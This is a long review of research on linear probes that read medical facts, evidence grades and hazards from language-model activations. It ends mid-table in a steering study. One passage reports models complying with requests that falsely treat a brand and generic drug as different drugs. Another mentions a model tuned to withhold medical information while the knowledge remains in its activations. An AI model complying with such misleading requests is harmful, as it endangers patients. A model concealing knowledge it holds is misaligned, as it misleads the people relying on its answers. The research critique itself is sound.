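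I would not rely on this result yet. A keyword search found only 38 facts about rare diseases. The confidence intervals for rare and common diseases were clearly separate in only four of the 16 comparisons, and one of those four, a perfect 1.0 for Llama on textbook questions, is based on just four facts. In styles other than textbook, the comparison apparently also includes facts whose textbook versions were used to train the probe.

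### Why the score falls on other exams

MedMCQA questions are much shorter than MedQA questions, but this difference in format does not explain the probe's weaker performance on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into patient stories like those in MedQA, without changing either answer. A question about a bite mark on a forearm, for instance, became the story of a 28-year-old woman in an emergency department. The average length rose from 14 to 58 words, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 for the original set to 0.559.

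The researchers argue that style and topic cannot explain the full loss of 0.21, because the largest losses they measured for each add up to only 0.149. By elimination, they attribute the rest to how the exam writers built the items, most plausibly to the wrong options, but they did not measure how deceptive those options are. The sum also depends on a favourable choice of layers. Using the fixed-layer loss of 0.160 for style and adding 0.031 for specialty gives 0.191, which leaves little of the 0.21 unexplained.

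Another experiment in the paper suggests that the wording of the answers contributed to the MedQA probe's low score on the original MedMCQA items. The probe scored 0.727 on the same 100 items when Claude rewrote the answers as well as the questions. The rewritten wrong answers were meant to make the same wrong claims, so their content is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score.

When rewriting the texts, Claude also tended to make correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words therefore reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA texts, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers.

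Mishra and colleagues reply that the probe is not just measuring length. When they trained and tested it on the original MedQA options, where counting words also gives 0.52, it still scored 0.653. This is fair evidence that the probe detects some signal. But the score on MedQA itself therefore falls by 0.12 without Claude's rewriting, exactly the loss reported for MMLU-medical, where the answers also kept their original wording. The change of question set may explain very little of the MMLU-medical loss. The length clue was also present in every style and specialty, so it could have made the losses across styles and specialties look smaller.

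The score on MedMCQA would still be about 0.09 below the score on the original MedQA options. Training and testing a probe on MedMCQA in its original wording could show why. If that probe also scored about 0.56, the items would be hard for models of this size. If it scored much higher, the direction would differ between the two exams. A probe trained on original MedMCQA items reached only 0.607 on the rewritten MedQA questions, which fits either explanation.

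### Questions written by patients

Mishra and colleagues also tested the MedQA probe on 84 unedited questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit and verified doctors had answered. Claude extracted one correct claim from each doctor's reply and wrote a false version with a small edit, either negating the claim or swapping a detail such as a drug or an organ. The true and false versions were almost the same length, and classifying them by word count gave an AUROC of 0.51.

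The probe scored 0.695 on Qwen and 0.680 on Llama, close to its scores on the questions that Claude had written in patient style. On the smaller Gemma models it scored 0.606 and 0.542, and 0.542 is not clearly better than guessing. The results for Qwen and Llama are encouraging because the length clue is absent. But Claude made some of the claims false by adding a negation, and the next cases show that the probe tends to label statements containing "not" as false. It may therefore have got some of these claims right because of the negation rather than their medical content.

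### The problem with "not"

In one exam question, a patient with schizophrenia is producing breast milk. The correct answer is that the drug bromocriptine is not likely to be the cause, but the probe on Llama gave that answer a probability of 0.000. Mishra and colleagues sorted 32 of this probe's most confident errors by hand. Seven were correct negated statements that the probe rated false. In 14 cases, it rated a plausible wrong answer true, such as one that attributed a patient's osteoarthritis to the immune system. In the other 11, it confidently rated the wrong answer true and the correct answer false for the same fact.

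Negation matters for drug safety because the negative controls in a reference set would become statements such as "this drug does not cause liver injury". It has also been central to the dispute over whether a truth direction exists. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly on negated sentences, and they concluded in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes had learned something that only coincided with truth in their training data.

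Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They model the activation of a statement on topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μᵢ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

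For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe that has seen no others learns the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Along the learned direction it comes to

2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

This is zero if the two vectors are equally long, and the probe then does no better than chance. Training on both kinds of statement separates t_G from t_P. Bürger and colleagues trained on simple sentences about topics such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, and found that t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3 8B. Mishra and colleagues suggest trying the same method on medical statements.

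### The wider dispute over a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, provided much of the evidence for a stable direction. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", in Llama 2 models. In the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being right or wrong.

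Marks and Tegmark have good evidence that truth probes aren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements tend to be false. They also reported that moving activations along the truth direction changed the model's true/false answers, a test that Bürger and colleagues left to future work.

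The statements in these studies are mostly short and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", a distinction a probe would need to assess claims about a disputed side effect. They also exclude question answering from their definition of truth, whereas Mishra and colleagues asked the model to judge answers to questions. Their probe may partly detect the "Yes" or "No" that the model is about to produce.

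Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the text and trained a new probe on it, whereas the other sceptics tested an existing probe on new text. If even the new probe does badly, the model must separate true from false less clearly. The team added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the text became less similar to the model's training data, and the largest of the ten models, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust. Negation did not hurt their non-linear probe, which supports the view that errors on negated statements come from the trained probes rather than the model's representations.

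Haller and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less accurately. Mishra and colleagues use the same measure to argue against them, since clinical notes have about seven times the perplexity of textbook questions and the probe still works on them to some extent. But the four styles rank in the same order by perplexity and by how much the probe's performance drops, as Haller and colleagues would predict, and 0.631 on clinical notes is a weak score. The two groups seem to me to disagree more about what counts as robust than about how the probe performs.

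Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, in which probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills but not between different families of tasks. Mishra and colleagues see their own results as a compromise, in which the direction is stable within one exam but fragile across exams. The evidence for simple statements supports some version of a truth direction. For medical questions in their original wording, an AUROC of 0.65 could reflect either such a direction or a collection of weaker cues.

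*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of how such a direction could arise. The researchers trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. If large models learn the distinction in this way, they could encode a false claim as true when it often appears in otherwise accurate medical text.

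### Calibration

Someone checking a single answer would want to know how likely it is to be correct, which AUROC does not show. Expected calibration error measures how far a probe's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. One sorts the cases into groups by their stated probability, usually ten groups of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |observed share correct − mean stated probability|

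where n_g is the number of cases in group g and n is the total. Suppose a probe gives ten answers a probability of 0.9 and six of them are correct, and gives another ten a probability of 0.2 and four are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, and each group contains half the cases, so the ECE is 0.25.

The medical probes had a mean ECE of 0.341. Mishra and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which passes the raw scores through another sigmoid curve fitted on separate cases. This lowered the ECE to 0.135 but could not raise the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, lowered the ECE only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the researchers' threshold for good calibration.

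That standard may be too strict for the final textbook test, which had only 100 cases. With those cases spread over ten groups, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The raw ECE of 0.341 is clearly bad, but the 0.135 after scaling may be mostly noise.

The best cutoff also varies with the style of the question. For Llama, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial style. A safety team that set its cutoff on textbook questions would have the wrong one for nearly everyone who writes in another style. A method called PING addresses calibration during the probe's training instead of afterwards.

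### Errors in long answers

Exam questions have one answer to check, while a chatbot's reply to a patient may contain dozens of claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as a model writes. They concentrated on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear token boundaries. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. Each entity's probe score was the highest score among its tokens.

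A linear probe tested on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used in its training, had an AUROC of 0.856 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.873 on Llama 3.3 70B. Measures based on the model's uncertainty about its own text stayed below 0.67. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.90, but this changes the model, so the method is not strictly a probe. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the linear probe on the 70B model caught 65% of unsupported ones.

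Errors in the labels limit how far one can trust these numbers. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on short quiz answers, which are much cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 lower on long text than a probe trained on long text. The gap was less than 0.05 when the long-text probe was tested on short answers.

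The focus on entities is a serious limitation for checking claims about adverse reactions. In the false statement "ibuprofen commonly causes deafness", the drug and the condition both exist, and only the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are like this and that their method does not reliably catch them. The probes may catch a few, because the labels sometimes covered whole phrases. Still, a high score on invented names and citations is little evidence that the probes can detect false claims about drug reactions.

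A more complex probe might help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes are significantly better than linear ones at detecting errors token by token. On the medical exam questions, however, a small neural network scored only 0.037 higher than logistic regression.

### Brand names and generic names

Zoloft and sertraline are the same antidepressant, so replacing one name with the other changes a statement's wording but not its truth, which makes the swap an unusually clean test. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" also removes the class ending "-profen", the kind of shortcut that Mo and colleagues studied. If a probe gave both names the same high score for bleeding, it could not be relying on the ending alone.

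The RABBITS study examined this kind of swap in medical exam questions and concluded, in the words of its title, that "language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks". A later study, *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), reports a related problem with Chinese medicines, where models rely too much on a drug's name to work out its ingredients. Both studies concern models' answers rather than probe scores. None of the drug-reaction results described so far comes from a brand-name swap, so they don't show whether a probe would still score as well after one.

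The question matters in practice because language models use different drug names depending on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, counted which names the models used. Among answers that mentioned sertraline by either its generic name or its brand name, Zoloft, the brand name appeared in 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to people asking for themselves. For the stimulant lisdexamfetamine, sold as Vyvanse, the shares were 67.1% and 85.0%. A probe trained only on generic names would therefore be applied to names outside its training data more often in conversations with patients than in those with doctors.

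Testing a drug-reaction probe on brand names would take little effort. Researchers could train it on generic names, then compare its scores for held-out drugs under both names. Lower scores for brand names could mean that the probe depends on spelling, or simply that the model doesn't recognise an obscure brand. Asking the model which ingredient each brand contains, and testing only the brands it identifies correctly, would help to separate these explanations.

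## Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

Language models can usually match a drug's brand name to its generic name, but they do not always use this knowledge. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues sent five models requests that treated two names for one drug as two different drugs. One request was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is the same drug, because Tylenol had new side effects. Some models complied with every request even though they could match such names. The models refused more often after the researchers changed the prompt or trained them further.

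If a clinical language model states a fact correctly when asked directly, a probe isn't needed to show that the model encodes it. It is harder to show that a model encodes facts that never appear in its answers. The usual evidence is a probe that predicts the right answer more often than the model gives it.

### What the labels add

Comparing a probe with the model's own answers is usually unfair, as it was in the Gemma 2 study, because the probe learns from labelled examples while the model is given only a question.

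Labels do more than help a probe find information in the activations. They also reveal how often each answer is correct, where the cutoff between two answers lies, and what the authors of the answer key meant by their terms. A model without examples has to guess all this, so it may do badly even if it has the relevant medical facts. Several comparisons are fairer:

| Comparison | What it helps to find out |
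|---|---|
| Put labelled examples in the prompt | Whether the model answers better once it has seen how the labels work |
| Compare the probabilities of the possible answers | Whether the right answer gets lost when the model writes text |
| Fine-tune the model on the probe's labels | Whether the model can learn to give the answer from the same examples |
| Train the probe on very few labels | How much of its score depends on the labels |
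| Test the probe on a different dataset | Whether its advantage survives without labels from the test's own source |
| Train a text classifier on the same labels | Whether the labels are enough without the language model |

A fine-tuned model may have learned the answer from the new examples instead of learning to express information it already contained. A probe may also have learned the answer from its training examples instead of detecting information already in the model.

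### Probes and answers on medical images

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) made most of these comparisons, but with questions about medical images instead of drugs. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions, most with two options. The questions came from one pathology dataset, PATH-VQA, and two radiology datasets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The probes trained on 820 to 1,000 labelled questions per dataset.

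Three of the models averaged 59.8% accuracy when they wrote out an answer, and 64.4% when the researchers instead took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The probes reached 78.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the 14-point gap between the probes and this second method is too large for text generation to explain, and that it reflects better access to the model's representations. But the probes learn from labelled examples and the second method uses none, so the gap could also come from what the probes learned in training.

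Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gap does come from there. They tested each probe on its own dataset and on the datasets it had not trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the result for the best of three probes trained on other datasets.

| Model and test set | Model's answer | Probe trained on the same dataset | Best probe trained elsewhere |
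|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B, PATH-VQA | 62.8 | 82.2 | 63.0 |
| InternVL3-1B, SLAKE | 75.7 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3-1B, VQA-RAD | 65.0 | 72.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, PATH-VQA | 56.8 | 83.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | 77.8 | 84.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, VQA-RAD | 64.6 | 73.0 | 60.8 |

Without labels from the test dataset, the probes did about as well as the model's own answers or worse. The probes did beat the written answers of a third model, LLaVA-V0-7B, but only about half of those answers were correct. The probes may have transferred poorly partly because pathology slides and X-rays look very different.

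A probe can learn something from its training labels even when the model sees no image. With a blank image in place of each scan, a probe on Llama 3.2 11B answered 68.4% of VQA-RAD questions correctly, while the model's written answers with the real scans were correct 68.1% of the time. A probe with the real scans reached 76.0%, so part of its advantage over the written answers depends on the image.

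The researchers fine-tuned two models on each dataset's full training set, then trained probes on at most 1,000 of the same questions. The probes still outperformed the models' own answers on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%). On PATH-VQA, where the gap had been widest before fine-tuning, the models' answers caught up with the probes. PATH-VQA has 9,804 training questions, compared with 1,943 for SLAKE and 820 for VQA-RAD, so fine-tuning may need more examples than training a logistic regression probe does.

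The best evidence that the models hold information missing from their answers comes from probes trained with few labels. With only 50 labelled examples, too few to teach a classifier much pathology, the probes scored above 71% on PATH-VQA, higher than most of the models' own answers. The true number of labels may be higher, though, because the researchers used a separate labelled set to choose which layer to probe in the main experiments.

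### The model's own probability of being correct

P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Mishra and colleagues calculated it for their medical exam questions, using the same yes/no prompt as for their probe:

P(True) = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

Here z_Yes and z_No are the model's logits, or raw scores, for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. If z_Yes is 2 and z_No is 1, P(True) is 0.73.

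P(True) equals σ(z_Yes − z_No), where z_Yes and z_No are the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" and σ is the sigmoid function used in the probe. The model rescales its last activation and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the result. P(True) is therefore roughly a linear probe on the final layer, with weights learned in the model's original training instead of from labelled medical facts.

The trained probe beat P(True) by 0.05 AUROC on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.04 on Gemma 3 4B. On the two larger models, the methods differed by at most 0.01 on Qwen 2.5 7B and tied on Llama 3 8B. When the writing style changed, P(True) lost less than the probe on those two models (0.063 against 0.095). The probe was trained on 400 labelled facts, and the researchers picked its best layer using the test cases. P(True) had neither advantage but roughly matched the probe on the larger models, so the results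 give no evidence that these models have medical knowledge missing from their output probabilities.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the probe is still more convenient because it needs only one forward pass, but P(True) also needs only one.

The probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. The probe scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than self-consistency, the agreement between several answers to the same question, and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next word. Token entropy did worse than guessing on Llama (0.46). A study that used only these two baselines would have found an impressive gap between the probe and the model's output, but that gap disappears on half the models when the baseline is P(True).

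A chatbot user doesn't see P(True), and the model may write a confident answer even when its P(True) for that answer is low. A developer could display P(True) without training a probe.

P(True) may be least useful for new drugs. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, to judge its own answers to general questions. The 32-billion-parameter version judged 84% of its answers correctly when the facts came from academic texts in its training data. For events after the training data ended, it judged 53% to 55% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers kept only those recent questions that the models consistently got wrong, which probably exaggerates the difference. Still, a medicine approved after a model's training would raise the same problem.

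### PING and calibration

*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (September 2025) describes PING, a method for training small probes on a frozen model to produce accurate and well-calibrated probabilities. The team, which included Berkowitz, the first author of the Gemma 2 study, tested PING on several models with general exam questions from MMLU and medical ones from MedMCQA.

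PING matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' generated answers and lowered expected calibration error by up to 96%. The accuracy result is modest, since it may include cases with no improvement. Better calibration helps people decide which answers to check, but it need not come from knowledge missing from the model's answers. A probe trained on labelled questions can learn how often answers are right, so a fair comparison would use the same labels to recalibrate the model's own probabilities. On a model tuned to withhold medical information, whose generated answers had an accuracy of zero, PING recovered 87% of the lost MedMCQA performance, which suggests that such tuning can leave the information in the activations.

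### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), proposed a definition of hidden knowledge that makes output probabilities part of the comparison. For a question q, pair every correct answer a with every wrong answer b, and let S be a method of scoring answers. Then

K(q) = share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b)

K is the AUROC of the score S over the possible answers to a single question. It measures external knowledge when S uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when S uses the model's activations, for example through a probe. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal K exceeds external K.

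In tests of three open models on general factual questions, internal K was on average 40% higher than external K in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). In some cases, a ranking based on the activations placed the correct answer above all the wrong ones, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The definition makes the comparison fairer because the model no longer has to write out the answer, but the probe still has the unfair advantage of learning from labels. In medicine, the results of Mishra and colleagues suggest hidden knowledge in, at most, their two smaller models. Their figures are not exactly K, because they pooled the scores of all their facts instead of comparing answers within each question.

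Hidden knowledge would be useful if a probe could pick the right answer from several the model had written. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried this on 100 open-ended questions about medical images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's choice was right 13 times, compared with 9 for a single answer from the model. For Llama 3.2 11B, the figures were 19 and 15. Gains of four questions could easily be due to chance. Even a probe that picked a correct answer whenever there was one would have been right only 19 times for Qwen and 27 for Llama, because for most questions none of the written answers was correct.

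Ye and colleagues report a gap between the probe and the model's own answers on rare facts, which would matter for little-studied drugs. They wrote multiple-choice questions about things that appeared only once in OLMo 2's training data. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, and a linear probe on its activations separated correct from incorrect cases with a score of 84%. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 63%.

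Ye and colleagues warn against comparing such different measures directly. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 92% of the questions about common subjects and 68% of those about rare ones, while the probe scored 72% on common subjects and 84% on rare ones. If the probe's scores measured how much the model knows, the model would know rare subjects better than common ones, which is hard to believe.

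### Grades of clinical evidence

In a June 2026 study of how well evidence supports medical claims, Tayebi Arasteh found one of the widest gaps between a probe's predictions and a model's own answers. A treatment that worked in several large trials deserves more confidence than one that worked in a single small study, so a model whose answers reflected this difference would be useful to doctors.

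The study collected 45,134 claims from public sources and gave 20,611 of them one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. It trained probes for 22 models on most of the graded claims. It also prompted the models to rate the strength of the evidence using the same four grades, either without examples or with two examples of each grade. Without examples, six models gave nearly the same grade every time or did not follow the format, so the study left them out of that comparison.

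| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Rank correlation with the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (median) | 47.1% | 0.718 | 0.342 |
| Stated grade, no examples (median) | 22.2% | – | −0.034 |
| Stated grade, eight examples (median) | 21.8% | – | 0.075 |
| Always "low" | 48.5% | 0.5 | – |
| Word-frequency classifier | – | 0.789 | – |

The AUROC here is the average of four values, one for each grade against the other three. With shuffled labels it fell to 0.448.

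The study compares the accuracies with 25%, the expected score from guessing at random among four grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims have the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, and 18 of the 22 probes did worse than that. A model that answered "moderate" every time would score 24.6%. The 25-point gap in accuracy could therefore come entirely from the probe having learned from its labels how common each grade was. The model couldn't learn this from the eight examples in the prompt, because they showed each grade equally often.

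The rank correlations are better evidence because they do not depend on how often a method uses each grade. They show that the probe orders the claims by grade to some extent and that the stated grades hardly do so at all. The comparison could still be fairer, because the probe's ranking comes from its probabilities for the four grades, while the model had to choose one word. One could calculate the same kind of score from the model's probabilities for the four words, which would be the counterpart of P(True). Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that other prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

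### Where the grades came from

It is doubtful that a model could know these grades at all, because of where they come from:

| Source | Graded claims | Origin of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Bands of an automatic score for risk of bias |
| Medical practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | "High", to reflect their standing before the trial |
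| US Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The task force's findings |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The task force's letter grades |

About 96% of the grades come from Trialstreamer, whose software estimates the probability that a trial has a low risk of bias, meaning its design has few flaws that could distort the result. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the claims by this score and called the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A fixed cutoff would have put nearly all the claims in one grade.

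These bands are relative to the collection, so the same trial could get a different grade in another set of trials. The models were not told about the bands in the prompt. A model could defensibly call a finding from a good randomised trial "high", but that answer would always be marked wrong because no claim from Trialstreamer has that grade.

Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 describe practices that a trial has since overturned. If a model trained on the later trial rated the evidence for such a practice as weak, its answer would be reasonable even though it disagreed with the grade.

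### Word counts do better than the probe

The word-frequency classifier in the first table does not use a language model. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words and letter sequences in a claim and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. It reached an AUROC of 0.789. With the same training labels, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.718, and the best probe reached 0.757.

The word-frequency classifier also did better in two further tests. In the first, Tayebi Arasteh checked how often each method correctly ordered two claims with different grades. The probes' success rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the word-frequency classifier's, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. In the second, a classifier given both the activations and the word-based score had an AUROC 0.056 lower than with the words alone.

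That last result is slightly odd, because a classifier given both inputs could ignore the activations and do as well as one given only the words. The drop suggests that the classifier fitted noise in the thousands of activation values, so the activations may contain a little more information than the comparison shows. After accounting for the word-based score, the probe's ranking still had a correlation of 0.114 with the grade. The paper reports that this correlation was not significant in any of the 22 models, but with 3,093 test claims the standard error should be only about 0.02.

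The probe detects more than crude features of the text, since it scored 0.113 higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, hedging words and word frequency. But much of its score probably comes from recognising the source of a claim. For example, every claim from the community task force calls something "an effective community health intervention", and the grade "high" never occurs in Trialstreamer. If the probe recognised "high" claims almost perfectly from their source, the other three grades would need an average AUROC of only about 0.62 to give 0.718 overall. Within a single source, the median AUROC was 0.599.

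This makes it hard to accept that the models "know" the grade and fail to state it. Tayebi Arasteh describes the signal as largely lexical but still concludes that the models carry information about evidence strength that they do not express. By the same reasoning, word frequencies also carry that information, and they predict the grade better than the models' activations do. The results show that someone with thousands of labels can predict these grades from a claim's wording, and that the wording can be recovered from the activations.

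### Other grading systems, truth and model size

A probe that detects evidence strength in general should work on a grading system it wasn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three systems (Trialstreamer and the two task forces) and tested them on the third. The AUROC was 0.520, no better than with shuffled labels. When Tayebi Arasteh held out whole medical topics instead, the median AUROC was 0.580. Single topics ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.0 for cardiovascular disease, and the highest values were for topics whose claims all came from one source.

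The probe's failure to transfer across grading systems is not decisive, because the systems measure different things. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades recommendations, while Trialstreamer scores how well single trials were conducted. Holding out Trialstreamer also leaves only 346 claims for training. The models could represent evidence strength in a general way that this test would miss, but the study found no sign that they do.

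Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the probe had merely found a truth direction. In the full collection, the direction for grade predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.842, because the two labels often coincide. In a subset built so that true and false claims were equally common within each grade, the AUROC fell to 0.504. The directions for grade and truth were also at right angles.

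That is reasonable evidence that this probe doesn't detect truth, but weaker evidence that models represent the strength of evidence separately from truth. The subset contained only two grades, "low" and "high". Almost all the "low" claims were trial results given that grade by a simple rule, and the "high" claims came from the task forces and the overturned practices. A probe could therefore separate the grades by source, and this one separated them almost perfectly (0.999). The right angle adds little evidence, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always within a degree or so of perpendicular.

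Larger models did not give better probes. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, then rose slightly to 0.725 at 32 billion. Reasoning models scored 0.022 lower than the others on average, and medical training made no reliable difference. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface word statistics, which a linear probe can easily pick up. Overfitting could also be responsible. The smallest Qwen3 model has activations of 1,024 numbers and the 14-billion one has 5,120, but the study used the same penalty on large weights for both, which left probes on the larger models more room to overfit.

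### Flagging weak claims

Tayebi Arasteh proposes using the signal to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. Probes trained to separate "low" and "very low" claims from the rest had a median AUROC of 0.692 and were right 70.6% of the time. Flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often, since 72.9% of the test claims were weak by this definition.

The probe can still help a reviewer who has time to check only some of the claims, because those with the highest scores are more likely to be weak than claims picked at random. According to the study, an ordinary text classifier finds weak claims about as well. The classifier would also work on the output of closed models.

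## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can score well on information that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂). The first is 1 for drugs that cause bleeding and −1 for drugs that don't, and the second represents another property of the drug. A probe with weights (1, 0) predicts bleeding perfectly. But if the later layers compute the answer from h₂ alone, changing h₁ doesn't change the answer.

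Real activations could easily contain unused information like this. Drugs that cause the same reaction often have similar vectors because their names occur in similar text, so a probe may separate drugs by reaction even if no later layer uses the difference.

### Erasing and adding a direction

Testing Harding's use criterion means editing the activation and checking the model's answers. If d is a direction of length 1, two common edits are

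erasure: h′ = h − (h · d) d

steering: h′ = h + α d

With d = (1, 0), erasure changes the activation (1, 3) to (0, 3), which no longer shows whether the drug causes bleeding. Steering the original activation with α = −2 changes it to (−1, 3), so the probe classifies a dangerous drug as harmless. If erasure changes the model's answer, the model was probably relying on the erased component. A change after steering shows that the model can respond to that component, but strong steering may move the activation far outside its normal range.

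In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT uses the grammatical properties a probe can read. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used and trained another, repeating this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

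| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words right before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities, such as people and places | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

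Erasing information about parts of speech hurt word prediction far more than erasing random directions did. Erasing information about where phrases start did not hurt it, although the probe had predicted phrase starts well. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for word prediction.

A result like the one for phrases applies only to the layer that researchers edit. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and erased phrase starts from the middle layers, accuracy fell a little. The method also removes only linear information, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was erased. After the researchers erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

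### Hazards in patient messages

The most direct medical test so far is the March 2026 study by Basu and colleagues, who tried to make models act on hazards that a probe could detect. Half of their 400 cases are short descriptions that one physician wrote, and the other half are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case as hazardous or benign. The 144 hazards include nine drug interactions, seven over-the-counter medicines that the patient should not take and six medicines unsafe with kidney disease.

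The models had to say whether each message contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and correctly identified 84.4% of the benign cases. A linear probe on layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference between the probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

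They then tried four ways of closing the gap. In the first, they used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can adjust, and changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In the second, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14 and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average values in detected hazards.

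The other two methods added a direction to Qwen's activations. In both cases, the direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1. One method added it at layer 22, which the researchers chose using the logit lens, which converts activations at any layer into predictions of the next word. They call this method activation patching, but it is steering by the definition above. The other method added the direction at layer 23, where the probe had performed best.

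| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted | Random control (corrected, disrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
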